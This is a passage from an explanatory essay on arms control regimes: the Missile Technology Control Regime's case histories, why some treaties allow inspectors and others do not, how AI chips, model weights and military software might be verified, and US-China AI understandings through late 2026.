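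The members keep a common list in two parts. Category I contains complete missiles, space rockets and large drones, along with their main subsystems and the factories that make them. Members should apply "a strong presumption to deny" such sales, and should never sell the factories. Category II contains propellants, materials and components, many with civilian uses, over which members have more discretion. Each government licenses its own exports, and no member can veto another's sale. Changing the list or admitting a member requires consensus.

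In 1993 the members extended the rules to missiles and drones of any size intended for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Officials then had to judge a buyer's intentions as well as a missile's range. The members left out manned aircraft, although an F-16 can carry a heavier load much farther than a Scud, and the United States had sold F-16s to Pakistan in the 1980s.

Exporters need to coordinate because a country that refuses a sale on its own loses the order without stopping the buyer if a competitor accepts it. If any of seven countries could supply a guidance system, and each independently refuses 90 per cent of requests, all seven refuse a given request only 48 per cent of the time. If each refuses 99 per cent, the buyer fails 93 per cent of the time. But if a single outsider is always willing to sell, the buyer always succeeds. The seven founders therefore had to be strict and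 also win over or deter every other country that could make the same goods.

The regime has no penalties, but one member, the United States, has a law that requires the president to punish foreign companies and governments for certain sales of items on the regime's shared list. The punishment is usually a two-year ban on US government contracts and some trade.

### The Condor II

After Argentina lost the Falklands War to Britain in 1982, its air force wanted a missile that could reach the islands from the mainland. The Condor II was meant to carry 500 kg over 1,000 km. Argentina's partners in the project, Iraq and Egypt, wanted a missile that could hit Israel. According to NTI, an American non-profit that studies weapons of mass destruction, Iraq agreed to pay just over three-quarters of the cost, a share worth more than $3 billion. Egypt acted as middleman and used its good relations with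 Washington. Argentina provided the site, the testing and its contacts with European suppliers. About 20 firms and more than 150 engineers from Western Europe worked on the project.

Argentina was shipping missile frames to Egypt by 1989, and Iraq went on receiving equipment into 1990. The MTCR's rules should have cut off the supply in 1987, because the main contractors were in West Germany, Italy and France, all founders of the regime.

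American prosecutors probably did more damage to the project. In 1988 they charged an Egyptian-born scientist, Abdelkader Helmy, with conspiring to export missile materials, and he later pleaded guilty to illegally exporting 436 pounds of a carbon fabric for rocket nozzles. Hosni Mubarak, Egypt's president, dismissed his defence minister over the smuggling, and Egypt left the project in 1989. Iraq stopped paying that year, after its war with Iran had ended and oil prices had dipped. NTI cites an estimate that Argentina would have had to find at least $6.6 billion to finish the missile alone, at a time when Argentine prices were rising by 40 per cent a month.

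Carlos Menem became president in 1989 and visited Washington that September, where he heard that Argentina could lose American credits if the missile programme continued. A year later, over his air force's objections, he told George H. W. Bush that the programme was over. Argentina shipped the parts abroad for destruction and handed over the last of them in 1993. That February, the United States agreed to sell it advanced computers, nuclear technology and aircraft guidance systems, and Argentina joined the regime a few months later. The Los Angeles Times' *Argentina Abolishes Missile Program With Iraq* (1993) quotes the defence minister, Oscar Camilion, as saying that the country would soon need "extremely high levels of technical cooperation".

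Money and American pressure explain the end of Argentina's missile programme better than the regime's rules do. The missile had never flown, and Argentina had runaway inflation and no outside funding for it, so the programme would probably have failed anyway, though Argentina might have sold the parts and knowledge to another country. The rules did give European governments an agreed reason to restrain their firms, and they allowed Menem to gain membership of the regime in return for giving up a programme he could no longer afford. United Nations inspectors later concluded that Iraq had not completed any missiles of this type.

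### Russian engines for India

In 1991 Glavkosmos, the trading arm of the Soviet space industry, agreed to sell India's space agency, ISRO, engines for a satellite launcher and the technology to make more, for about $350 million. The engines were cryogenic, meaning they burned gases kept liquid at extremely low temperatures. Such fuel is awkward for a missile that has to be ready at short notice, and no country has fielded a missile with a cryogenic engine, according to The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026). The regime's guidelines, reproduced in the U.S. Government's *Missile Technology Control Regime* (1993), are "not designed to impede national space programs". But the regime's control list treats a space rocket as a missile, because much of the technology is the same.

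Neither Russia nor India belonged to the regime. In a May 1992 statement that FAS reproduces, the State Department said all the members had found Russia's sale to India inconsistent with their guidelines. The United States then imposed two-year sanctions on Glavkosmos and ISRO, and said it might lift them if the deal ended. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Indo-Russian Space Deal Draws US Ire*, S. K. Singh, a former Indian foreign secretary, asked what right the Americans had to keep missiles for themselves and deny them to everyone else.

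The sanctions did not stop the sale. In 1993 the Clinton administration threatened more sanctions but also offered Russia access to the commercial satellite launch market and a part in building the American space station. That July Yuri Koptev, the head of the Russian Space Agency, announced that Russia would follow the MTCR's rules and would sell India finished engines without the technology to make them. Glavkosmos objected, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Russians Up in Arms About Cancellation of Rocket Deal*.

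India Environment Portal's *Russia's selfish volte face* (1993) reports that Koptev told a parliamentary hearing in Moscow that good relations with the United States would bring in about $600 million, against $350 million from India. He also said that cancelling the technology transfer would remove a potential competitor in satellite launches. India eventually got seven engines, and The Moscow Times' *Rocket Engines to India* adds that Indian scientists claimed to have already received the drawings. Russia joined the regime in 1995.

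Export revenue best explains Russia's decision to change the contract. It gave up the original terms for something worth $250 million more, which the United States could offer because it controlled access to the larger market. The regime's definitions allowed Washington to treat the sale of an engine for launching weather satellites as a missile sale. Koptev's remark about competitors gives some support to Indians who suspected that the dispute was partly commercial. India did not fly its own cryogenic engine successfully until January 2014, two decades after the contract changed.

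### Chinese missiles for Pakistan

China's M-11 could carry 500 kg over 300 km, exactly the MTCR's threshold. In June 1991 the Bush administration imposed sanctions on China for selling M-11 technology to Pakistan. The sanctions affected sales of supercomputers, satellites and missile technology. China promised to abide by the MTCR's guidelines, and the United States lifted the sanctions in March 1992. Gordon Oehler, a former CIA official, later testified that China had delivered 34 complete missiles to Pakistan in November 1992.

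Kan (2002) describes what followed in *China's Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*. In August 1993 the Clinton administration found that China had shipped M-11 equipment, though not whole missiles, and imposed new sanctions. It lifted them in November 1994 after China promised not to export missiles of this class. Reports then accumulated that China was helping Pakistan build a missile factory. American officials who wanted to avoid another confrontation could point to gaps in the evidence, and one explanation for their inaction was that the missiles were still in crates at a Pakistani air base. In September 1999 the CIA publicly confirmed that Pakistan had M-11s. The State Department replied that it needed a "high standard of evidence".

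In November 2000, eight years after the delivery, the Clinton administration formally found that China had transferred complete missiles. It waived the penalties the same day because China had made another promise. In early 2001 a Chinese company reportedly sent Pakistan 12 shipments of components for newer missiles, and in September the Bush administration imposed sanctions again. China published its export control list in August 2002, two months before a summit between its president and George W. Bush.

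In the cheater's calculation, the chance of detection, *p*, was high, because American intelligence seems to have known about the missiles for years. But the loss after detection, *L*, was small and usually temporary. The sanctions also hurt American satellite makers, and the United States lifted each round in return for a promise, so China could offer much the same promise three times.

American pressure best explains when China made its pledges and probably explains why it stopped selling complete missiles, but not why it kept helping with components and factories. The sums seem too small for export revenue to be the main reason. Pakistan was China's partner against India, so China benefited from Pakistan being able to make its own missiles, whether or not the help paid well. China had also broken no treaty. By making the transfer of whole missiles the gravest offence, the rules encouraged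 a shift to parts and advice, which are harder to detect and classify.

### Who gets in

China applied to join the regime in 2004. Zaborsky's *Does China Belong in the Missile Technology Control Regime?* says China hoped to resume launching American satellites and perhaps to join the International Space Station. Zaborsky favoured admission, partly because sanctions had little effect on Chinese firms that did no business with Americans, and because joint projects would give China more to lose. Others feared that China, with its habit of reading rules narrowly, could use the consensus rule to block new controls.

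The members met in Seoul that October and did not admit China. An American official told the magazine Arms Control Today, "They're not there yet". The United States had sanctioned eight Chinese companies in the preceding weeks. Karp describes the outcome as an American veto and a lost opportunity. His view has some merit, since a major power that still exported rocket technology stayed outside the regime. But according to American diplomatic cables, Chinese parts were reaching Iran through North Korea as late as 2010.

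India was a target of the rules in 1992 and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. In 2008 it promised to follow the regime's guidelines, and Washington then worked to get it admitted. India applied in June 2015, but Italy blocked the application that October because of an unrelated dispute over two Italian servicemen whom India had arrested. The second serviceman went home at the end of May 2016, and India joined in June. Nine other countries had also applied in 2015, and the members admitted none of them that year.

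US policy is that a new member without recognised nuclear status must give up missiles above the threshold. India kept all its missiles, including one with a range of about 5,000 km. Ukraine had kept its Scuds when it joined in 1998. South Korea had accepted a limit of 180 km in 1979. The United States raised that limit to 300 km when South Korea joined in 2001 and to 800 km in 2012, then dropped it in 2021. Karp defends such deals as the way the regime grew. India could also say that, unlike China, it had not sold missiles to anyone dangerous. But Washington wanted India as a counterweight to China, and this seems to have mattered more than the written policy on new members.

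### What got through

North Korea, Iran and Pakistan have all fielded missiles with ranges over 1,000 km. North Korea sold missiles to the other two, and Pakistan's first medium-range missile, the Ghauri, was based on a North Korean design. Karp cites an analysis suggesting that the missiles North Korea exported depended on Russian supplies and technology. If so, some of the help came from inside the regime. Karp calls Russia's compliance "dubious or its law enforcement comical". Cruise missiles have spread further. Three states had them in 1987, and by 2021, 23 states and one armed group did.

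Karp, however, counts the programmes that ended. In the late 1980s roughly a dozen countries were considering missiles of intercontinental range, and by 2012 only India, Iran, North Korea and possibly Pakistan were. He credits the regime along with the end of the Cold War and the decline of wars between states. Alberque and Wright think the regime delayed programmes by making missiles slower and more expensive to develop, but that a state willing to pay will probably succeed. Mistry similarly argues in *Beyond the MTCR* that the regime may weaken a government's resolve for a while but cannot prevent it from building missiles in the end. The longest measurable delay in the three episodes was to India's cryogenic engine, which was for launching satellites.

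The members tried to reach beyond the exporters with the Hague Code of Conduct of November 2002, which is open to any state. Subscribers promise restraint in developing ballistic missiles, exchange information once a year and announce launches in advance, but they may keep and build missiles. The code had 143 subscribers by 2021. It does not cover cruise missiles, and China did not sign it. In August 2026 the United States and 40 other countries called on all states to give at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile tests and space launches, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik (*美國及另外40國呼籲對發射彈道導彈進行提前通報*, 2026). Russia, China and India did not join the call.

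### The drone exception

The rules placed little burden on the United States as long as they mostly stopped other countries' sales. Armed drones changed that, because the Reaper, a large American drone, counted as a Category I missile and Washington was supposed to refuse almost every request for it. China, which was not a member, sold armed drones to countries that the United States had turned away.

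In 2018 the United States proposed looser treatment for drones that fly slower than 800 km an hour. The other members did not reach consensus, so on 24 July 2020 the Trump administration announced that it would treat "a carefully selected subset" of these drones as Category II. The Biden administration kept the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes*. On 15 September 2025 the State Department went further, saying it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of manned fighters, which the regime does not cover. Reuters' *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* (2025) reported that this made it possible to sell Saudi Arabia more than 100 Reapers.

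There is a reasonable case for the change. A slow drone is closer to an aircraft than to a ballistic missile, and friendly governments can apply to buy fighters that carry far more. But a cryogenic engine is also poorly suited to missiles, and the United States still applied the control list strictly in 1992, when the seller was Russian. The difference is that with drones, the United States was losing sales itself.

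The other members could not stop this, because each government interprets the rules for its own exports. As a result, in 2026 the regime's list still classes large drones with missiles, while the United States, the regime's strongest member, sells them as aircraft. Some in Washington want to go further. *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, from the think tank CSIS, argues that selling faster and more lethal American missiles and drones to chosen partners is "part of the solution", and that the presumption of denial impedes these sales.

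### Why realists expect this kind of regime

A supplier regime lets its members protect their lead while giving up little. They keep and improve their own missiles, and they may help each other, as the United States does by supplying Britain with the Trident missile for its nuclear submarines. They admit no inspectors, so they expose no secrets. Critics outside the regime call it a cartel, and American restrictions on AI chips have drawn the same complaint.

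Grieco's formula shows how such an arrangement can appeal to a state that cares about relative gains even when it loses money. Suppose that refusing to sell costs the supplier 1 and sets a potential rival back by 10. Then *V* is −1 and *W* is −10, so the deal is worth

*U* = −1 − *k*(−10 + 1) = −1 + 9*k*,

which is positive whenever *k*, the state's sensitivity to the gap, is above one-ninth. A state that cared only about its own income would never agree. An institutionalist would reply that *V* should include the supplier's own safety, which improves when fewer governments can hit its cities or its troops. With that correction both theories predict the refusal to sell, and the case for realism has to rest on who wrote the rules, who escaped them and who punished the violations.

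On those points the evidence for realism is strong, but realism does not explain everything. The lead that the rules protected was mostly American, and Italian and German companies gave up sales to protect it. Their governments may have been yielding to Washington, or they may have wanted the same result and needed assurance that French or British firms would not take the orders. The second explanation is institutionalist. Members tell each other which sales they have refused and agree to consult before approving a similar one. A government that refuses a sale therefore has some reason to expect that other members won't make it instead, and it also learns which buyers are seeking which items.

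The shared list has probably been the regime's most useful product. Experts from the member states keep revising it, the Security Council has drawn on it for its own missile sanctions, and China modelled its 2002 controls on it without being a member. Glaser's test is to consider what the United States could have done alone. It could have pressed each supplier separately, as it pressed Argentina and Russia, but it would have had to argue each time about what counted as a missile part. Karp thinks cooperation without the regime would have been more improvised and less satisfactory, which seems a fair estimate of the regime's independent effect.

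| Question | What happened | Closest theory |
|---|---|---|
| **Who joins?** | Seven allies, then 28 more by consensus, often with inducements; China applied and stayed out. | Institutionalism for the small start, offensive realism for later admissions |
| **What does it restrict?** | Sales to others, never the members' own missiles. | Offensive realism |
| **How much inspection?** | None of the members; buyers promise not to misuse or resell. | Offensive realism |
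| **What exemptions?** | Members' arsenals, manned aircraft and, for the United States, large drones. | Offensive realism |
| **What follows a violation?** | American sanctions, which Washington has often waived. | Offensive realism |
| **Does it survive a shift in power?** | In form. No member has left, but the leader loosened the rules once outsiders could compete. | None fits well |

The offensive realist prediction for the last question was that the rising state would demand new terms or leave. China never joined the regime, and the United States changed the terms after China had begun to take its customers. That is still close to the spirit of the theory, in which the strongest state follows rules while they serve its position. An institutionalist can answer that the other 34 members did not follow the American example and abandon the list, and that Russia and Ukraine both remain members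 while they fire missiles at each other. But Russian and Ukrainian membership is weak evidence, because the rules do not limit the missiles that members build or use.

The MTCR's founders were also allies, so it is a poor guide to whether rivals can restrain each other. It does show how a group of leading states treats other states, and what the strongest of them does when restraint harms its interests.

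## Why some regimes are inspected and others are not

Of the three regimes, only the Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors. The Missile Technology Control Regime has little use for them because its members do not limit their own missiles. The lack of inspectors in the Biological Weapons Convention is harder to explain, since it is as complete a ban as the chemical treaty and has nearly the same members. The most useful research on this question starts from the drawbacks of inspection for the state being inspected.

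### The transparency-security trade-off

The world spent about 2.2 per cent of its output on armed forces in 2016. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) asks why rivals arm to get their way in disputes when they could in principle negotiate the same outcome and keep the money. The usual explanation is that they fear secret cheating. That explanation is incomplete because a state can remove the fear by giving its rival enough access to see its missile factories, which, unlike its resolve, can be observed.

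An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned weapons also learns how to attack the base. Coe and Vaynman model this tradeoff with two states that bargain repeatedly over a dispute. One state can arm, and the other can respond by arming too, imposing sanctions or going to war. The first state also chooses whether to allow monitoring, which makes secret arming easier to detect but improves its rival's prospects in a war or an arms race.

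Without a deal, the first state arms because a stronger position brings it better offers, and both states bear the costs. A deal saves those costs, and part of the saving can reward the first state for not arming. Monitoring must be good enough that this state would rather keep its reward than risk detection, but it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the deal. If the first condition requires more openness than the second allows, the two states cannot agree, however much they would save. The main results still hold in an appendix where Coe and Vaynman let both states arm.

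The earlier calculation of when cheating pays gives a simplified illustration. If cheating gains a state 100 and detection costs it 50, inspectors need at least a two-thirds chance of catching a violation to deter it. Suppose that the deal saves the monitoring state 20, that complete access to its rival would give it a military advantage worth 25, and that this advantage grows in proportion to the chance of detection. The monitoring state will keep the deal only if that chance is no higher than 80 per cent, so a deal is possible between 67 and 80 per cent. If complete access were worth 40, the ceiling would fall to 50 per cent, and no deal would be possible because deterrence requires at least 67 per cent.

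The model's most surprising result is that the two states can always reach a deal, even over a decisive weapon, if inspections reveal nothing except violations. Under perfect monitoring, the victim learns of a violation at once and responds as it would have without a treaty, so signing leaves it no worse off. This weakens Mearsheimer's argument that military cheating is too dangerous to risk. But a country that has closed its factories and lost its engineers under a treaty may respond more slowly than one that never signed. The model also leaves out the budget for inspections, which is reasonable for missile plants but less so for tens of thousands of biology laboratories.

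The model also predicts that two rivals will make a deal without inspectors if each can monitor the other well enough with its own spies and satellites. If they can't, they will admit inspectors who would learn little beyond whether each side is complying, but they will make no deal if inspectors would learn too much else.

### Iraq and the interwar powers

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Yet it went on obstructing inspectors, and American officials concluded that it had something to hide. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting his life. The United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with plotters. The inspectors needed to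 see palaces where he lived and to question the security office that had hidden the weapons programmes and was also in charge of his personal safety. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed involved such places.

The evidence about Saddam's motive is strong and includes captured recordings of his meetings. Coe and Vaynman also argue that without the trade-off there would have been no war in 2003. This is less certain, because Iraq had lied about its biological weapons until 1995, and a government in Washington that wanted Saddam gone might not have accepted any assurance from inspectors.

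In the 1920s and 1930s, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in plain view, so the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 needed no inspectors. Aircraft factories could switch from airliners to bombers, and French conscription supplied trained mechanics for a wartime air force. Limits on these forces would have required inspectors, and Britain refused to admit any because it wanted to hide its weakness from France, a friendly country. British stocks of war material had run so low that the minister in charge of the navy spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". If French inspectors had seen this, France might have stopped trusting Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

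Coe and Vaynman think that inspectors could have verified such limits, because the Allies had inspected Germany after the First World War and believed that the system worked. But Germany could still hide a good deal, even though it had been defeated and had to admit inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, cite a historian's finding that the inspectors struggled to tell machines for making weapons from ordinary ones, and that the firm Rhein-Metall disguised its artillery production as railway work. Germany had about 7,000 factories, many of which could make both weapons and civilian goods.

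### Telling military from civilian use

Vaynman and Volpe explain why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Almost all technology is dual-use to some degree, so they replace that label with two measures. Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian use. It depends on a technology's physical features, how people make and deploy it, and how fast a civilian version can become a weapon. A treaty needs more monitoring when the two uses are harder to tell apart. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors will learn more about matters outside the treaty when the technology is more widely used.

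A warship is easy to recognise but belongs to a large fleet with many secrets, so states have usually relied on their own intelligence to check naval limits. A uranium enrichment plant looks much the same whether it makes reactor fuel or bomb material, but it is separate from the rest of a country's forces, so inspecting it reveals little about tanks or submarines. That helps explain why so many governments accept intrusive nuclear inspections. Prospects for agreement are worst for technologies that are both hard to recognise and widely used.

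Of the 24 technologies that Vaynman and Volpe studied, five have been in this worst category in recent decades: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, space technology and biotechnology. The Biological Weapons Convention is nearly the only arms control agreement on any of them, and it has no inspectors. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to put the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The last round failed in the same years that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspect each other's missiles. This comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of the technology, although the Reagan administration also had missile defence plans that a ban on anti-satellite weapons might have hampered.

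Chemical agents are hard to distinguish from industrial chemicals, but only specialised units handled the weapons. Inspectors could therefore learn few military secrets, and most of the information at risk belonged to companies. This fits the chemical industry's part in shaping the inspection rules. Pathogens are even harder to check, because a few flasks can hold the material for a weapon and ordinary laboratories have the equipment. Inspecting biological sites also puts more secrets at risk. The United States raised both problems in 2001, objecting that there were too many sites to check and too many commercial and defence secrets inside them.

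However, the chemical and biological cases are less different than their categories suggest. Vaynman and Volpe describe both kinds of weapon as handled by specialised units and both industries as part of everyday economic life, yet they class chemical technology as easier to inspect than biotechnology. There are reasons for this, but scholars may find the judgement easier to make when they already know which treaty has inspectors.

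Complete long-range missiles have been easy to recognise since about 1970 and have few uses, so by these measures they are among the best candidates for arms control. The missile regime does not test this, because it limits exports rather than the missiles themselves. Vaynman and Volpe note that the seller, not the buyer, violates such a regime. They also consider supplier regimes a difficult test of their theory, because bargaining among allies may matter more than the technology.

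### Nuclear treaties with inspectors

The nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow limited weapons that, unlike chemical weapons, both sides thought could decide a war. Officials knew from the start that inspections involved a trade-off. In 1951 the CIA warned in a report that more thorough inspections would catch more Soviet concealment but disclose more American secrets. A proposed missile freeze failed in 1964, but the SALT I agreement of 1972 succeeded without inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe attribute it to missiles becoming easier to tell apart from space rockets, because missiles by then stood in underground silos while space rockets had grown larger and still used open launch pads. If the second explanation is right, better sensors alone may not make a technology easy to monitor.

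The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 covered smaller missiles on mobile launchers, which could move at night and avoid detection by satellites. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time. Moscow refused, and American officials eventually realised they could not accept such inspections themselves, because Soviet inspectors might have gained access to work on radar and stealth aircraft. In the second round, the Americans asked for access to a single missile factory. A sensor there would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type, without revealing technical details of the others. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their generals' secrecy mostly hid waste and incompetence.

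The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty comes very close to the evidence that would favour institutionalism, because a better inspection procedure helped secure an agreement after earlier talks had failed over verification. But Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power between the two rounds of talks, so the agreement cannot be credited to the new procedure alone. The inspections ended in 2001. The United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a banned cruise missile.

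New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. The two governments stopped the inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, a year into its full-scale war in Ukraine, but said it would respect the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reports that Moscow had offered to extend the limits and Washington had declined to discuss it. A few days before the expiry, Donald Trump had said, "We'll just do a better agreement" (Averre, 2026, *Trump’s Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem*). He wanted the new agreement to include China.

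China has little reason to accept limits. Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads, compared with more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal that the United States and Russia would do nothing drastic for six months. On 19 November 2026 the presidents of all three countries announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limits, according to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Trump said that morning that the Chinese had asked whether the United States would give up 2,000 weapons, which he called "a hard thing".

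The treaty lapsed even though the two largest nuclear powers had worked out how to inspect each other without revealing too much. The trade-off can explain why a treaty has inspectors, but not why governments stop wanting the treaty. In this case, a war and China's growing arsenal probably mattered more. Offensive realists would have expected the rising state to demand new terms, but the United States demanded them.

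### Domestic upheaval and the taboo on gas

Political upheaval inside a rival state can make an agreement more likely. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and argues that many came when one side had become less sure what the other wanted. A new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or mass protests can cause such doubt, even if nobody knows whether the change is for the better. States that had relied on informal trust then sign lightly monitored agreements as a hedge. States that had expected each other to cheat may risk an agreement, but only with intensive monitoring.

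Glaser's comparison between cheating and racing shows how the second path could work. Suppose that undetected cheating would cause 100 units of harm and a race would cause 20. A government that sees a 90 per cent chance of its rival cheating would need inspectors to catch at least 78 per cent of violations before it preferred an agreement to a race. If a change of leadership in the rival state lowered that estimate to 50 per cent, a detection rate of 60 per cent would be enough. If the rival will tolerate inspections only up to a detection rate of 70 per cent, the change makes a deal possible even though neither side trusts the other.

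Vaynman thinks the doubt that domestic upheaval creates between rivals can be enough to lead to arms control. In late 1986 Gorbachev's advisers were trying to interpret Ronald Reagan's falling popularity and the Iran-Contra scandal, while American officials were arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders meant what they said. Jervis also traced the arms control of those years to Soviet domestic change, but he credited liberalisation. The chemical treaty fits Vaynman's argument fairly well, since negotiators finished it just after the Soviet Union collapsed. The germ weapons protocol does not, because a new American administration rejected it in its first year, but she claims only that upheaval helps on average. The three theories treat the state as a single actor, so they do not predict that domestic change will create openings for agreement, although Glaser's version of defensive realism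 leaves room for changes in what governments believe about each other.

Another explanation concerns moral judgement. In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), the political scientist Richard Price traces the revulsion against gas partly to an accident of history. In 1899 governments at The Hague renounced shells designed to spread asphyxiating gas, before any army had made much use of them, so many people already regarded gas as illegitimate when it appeared on the battlefield in 1915. Governments later repeated the condemnation until it became part of how a civilised state was supposed to behave. Price argues that neither the cruelty of gas nor its limited usefulness can explain the revulsion, because armies have kept many weapons that are as cruel or unreliable.

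The taboo helps explain why Syria and Russia deny using chemical weapons when they might have gained more by frightening their enemies openly. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, point out that Syria's violations did not lead to many chemical attacks by other states. A taboo could explain that, and so could most armies having no use for gas. But a taboo cannot explain why chemical weapons are inspected and biological weapons are not, since biological weapons provoke at least as much disgust.

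### How far the comparison goes

The chemical and biological weapons regimes are the most alike of the three, but their treaties differ in many ways besides technology. Diplomats wrote the biological convention by 1972, when Moscow still rejected foreign inspectors on principle, and the chemical one after the INF Treaty had set a precedent for inspections. Negotiators had that precedent when they tried to add inspections to the biological convention, and they still failed in 2001, which supports the technological explanation. But the Soviet Union had collapsed by then and the United States had less need of a bargain, which could also explain the failure.

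Military usefulness is the hardest factor to separate from the others. If chemical weapons had been able to win wars, the great powers would have had more to gain from cheating and more secrets to protect. They might then have rejected the inspectors they accepted in 1993. The nuclear treaties show that rivals can inspect each other's useful weapons, but those treaties involve only two countries, each of which kept enough warheads to destroy the other.

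The scholars also knew how their cases had ended before they explained them. The three large arms races that Coe and Vaynman chose differ widely in period and weapon and account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but three is a small sample. Vaynman and Volpe avoided this problem by covering every weapon technology they could identify. However, their classifications are matters of judgement, and only a handful of technologies fall into the worst category.

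### Where AI falls

The parts of AI rate differently on these measures. Chips are physical objects, a trained model is a file, and military software is part of a weapon or a command system. The table's placements of AI are inferences, because no treaty has yet tested them.

| Technology | Can outsiders tell military from civilian use? | How widely is it used? | Inspection so far |
|---|---|---|---|
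| **Chemical agents** | With difficulty | Little by armed forces, widely by industry | Routine, with protection for trade secrets |
| **Pathogens** | Hardly | Widely in medicine and farming; some secret defence work | None |
| **Long-range missiles** | Yes, but not always their parts | Little | Under US-Soviet and US-Russian treaties |
| **AI chips** | Hardly, though outsiders may be able to count them | Widely by both | None |
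| **Model weights** | Hardly | Increasingly by both | None |
| **Military AI software** | Only by examining the code | Increasingly by armed forces | None |

Vaynman and Volpe rate semiconductors and high-performance computers as highly integrated, with military uses that are hard to distinguish from civilian ones. They left both out of their test because neither is a weapon or a platform for one. They add that states have never seriously considered limiting such technologies, so the rating does not show that an attempt would fail. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey 2024), a paper by an OpenAI employee, applies the two measures to the stages of building a general AI model. Hickey finds compute the most promising stage at which to tell civilian from military work, even though the same computers can run climate models or simulations for military planning.

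Inspectors may not need to tell military uses from civilian ones if an agreement restricts both. Coe and Vaynman observe in a footnote that the interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Spies could have checked such a ban, but it would have badly hurt the civilian economy. A cap on all very large AI training runs would work in the same way. Advanced chips come from few factories and sit in large buildings that use a great deal of electricity, so inspectors could count them without judging what they were for, as some schemes for inspecting data centres assume. But the cap would prevent medical and commercial uses as well as military ones.

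Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, do badly on both measures. A thief or an official can copy them onto a small drive, and nothing about the file shows its purpose. Hickey's examples include a medical model that could be adapted for battlefield triage and a customer service model that could analyse intelligence. An inspector with full access to the weights could also copy the model. Limits on the chips needed to train or run a model at scale would avoid some of these problems.

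The trade-off is most severe for military software. A rival may see that a drone is a weapon without knowing whether its software can choose a target alone. To find out, inspectors would need access to the code, from which they might also learn how to defeat the drone. The problem would be worse for a secretive state, where inspectors have more to discover, so Coe and Vaynman expect open societies to reach agreements more easily. On that reasoning, China would have more to fear from inspection than the United States, although American companies also guard their models closely.

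Vaynman and Volpe expect that attempts to limit military AI itself will fail. They suggest that governments should agree on rules for conduct instead, because others can observe what a state does with a system more easily than what it owns. Such rules can work without inspectors, but a government learns of a violation only after the damage is done.

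## US-China understandings and other AI pledges without inspection

The United States and China have reached several understandings about AI since 2024, all of which concern conduct. None limits the chips, models or weapons either country may have, and none allows foreign inspections. Other governments and some AI companies have made pledges of the same kind.

### From Lima to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials first held government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of the technology and the Chinese about American restrictions, and no second round followed under Joe Biden. In Lima that November, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government put a sentence about this in its own summary of the meeting, which *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) wrongly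 describes as a signed agreement.

The sentence covers only the decision to use the weapons, not software that detects incoming missiles, ranks targets or advises a president who has minutes to decide. American policy was already broader. Since 2022 it had kept a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing or carrying out the president's decision.

Talks resumed after Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The two presidents had agreed on a government dialogue about AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Trade negotiators held the first round in September. He Yadong, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry, said it took place under the existing arrangements for trade talks, then in their eighth round. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, pressed at those meetings for a channel for the two governments to warn each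 other of AI incidents, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September. That night the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announcing the incident channel and a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI, with the next exchange due by November. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026).

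The November session is hard to trace. On 8 October a reporter asked Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend, and she referred the reporter to the responsible department. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later neither government had announced a date. The presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and their conversation may have been the November exchange.

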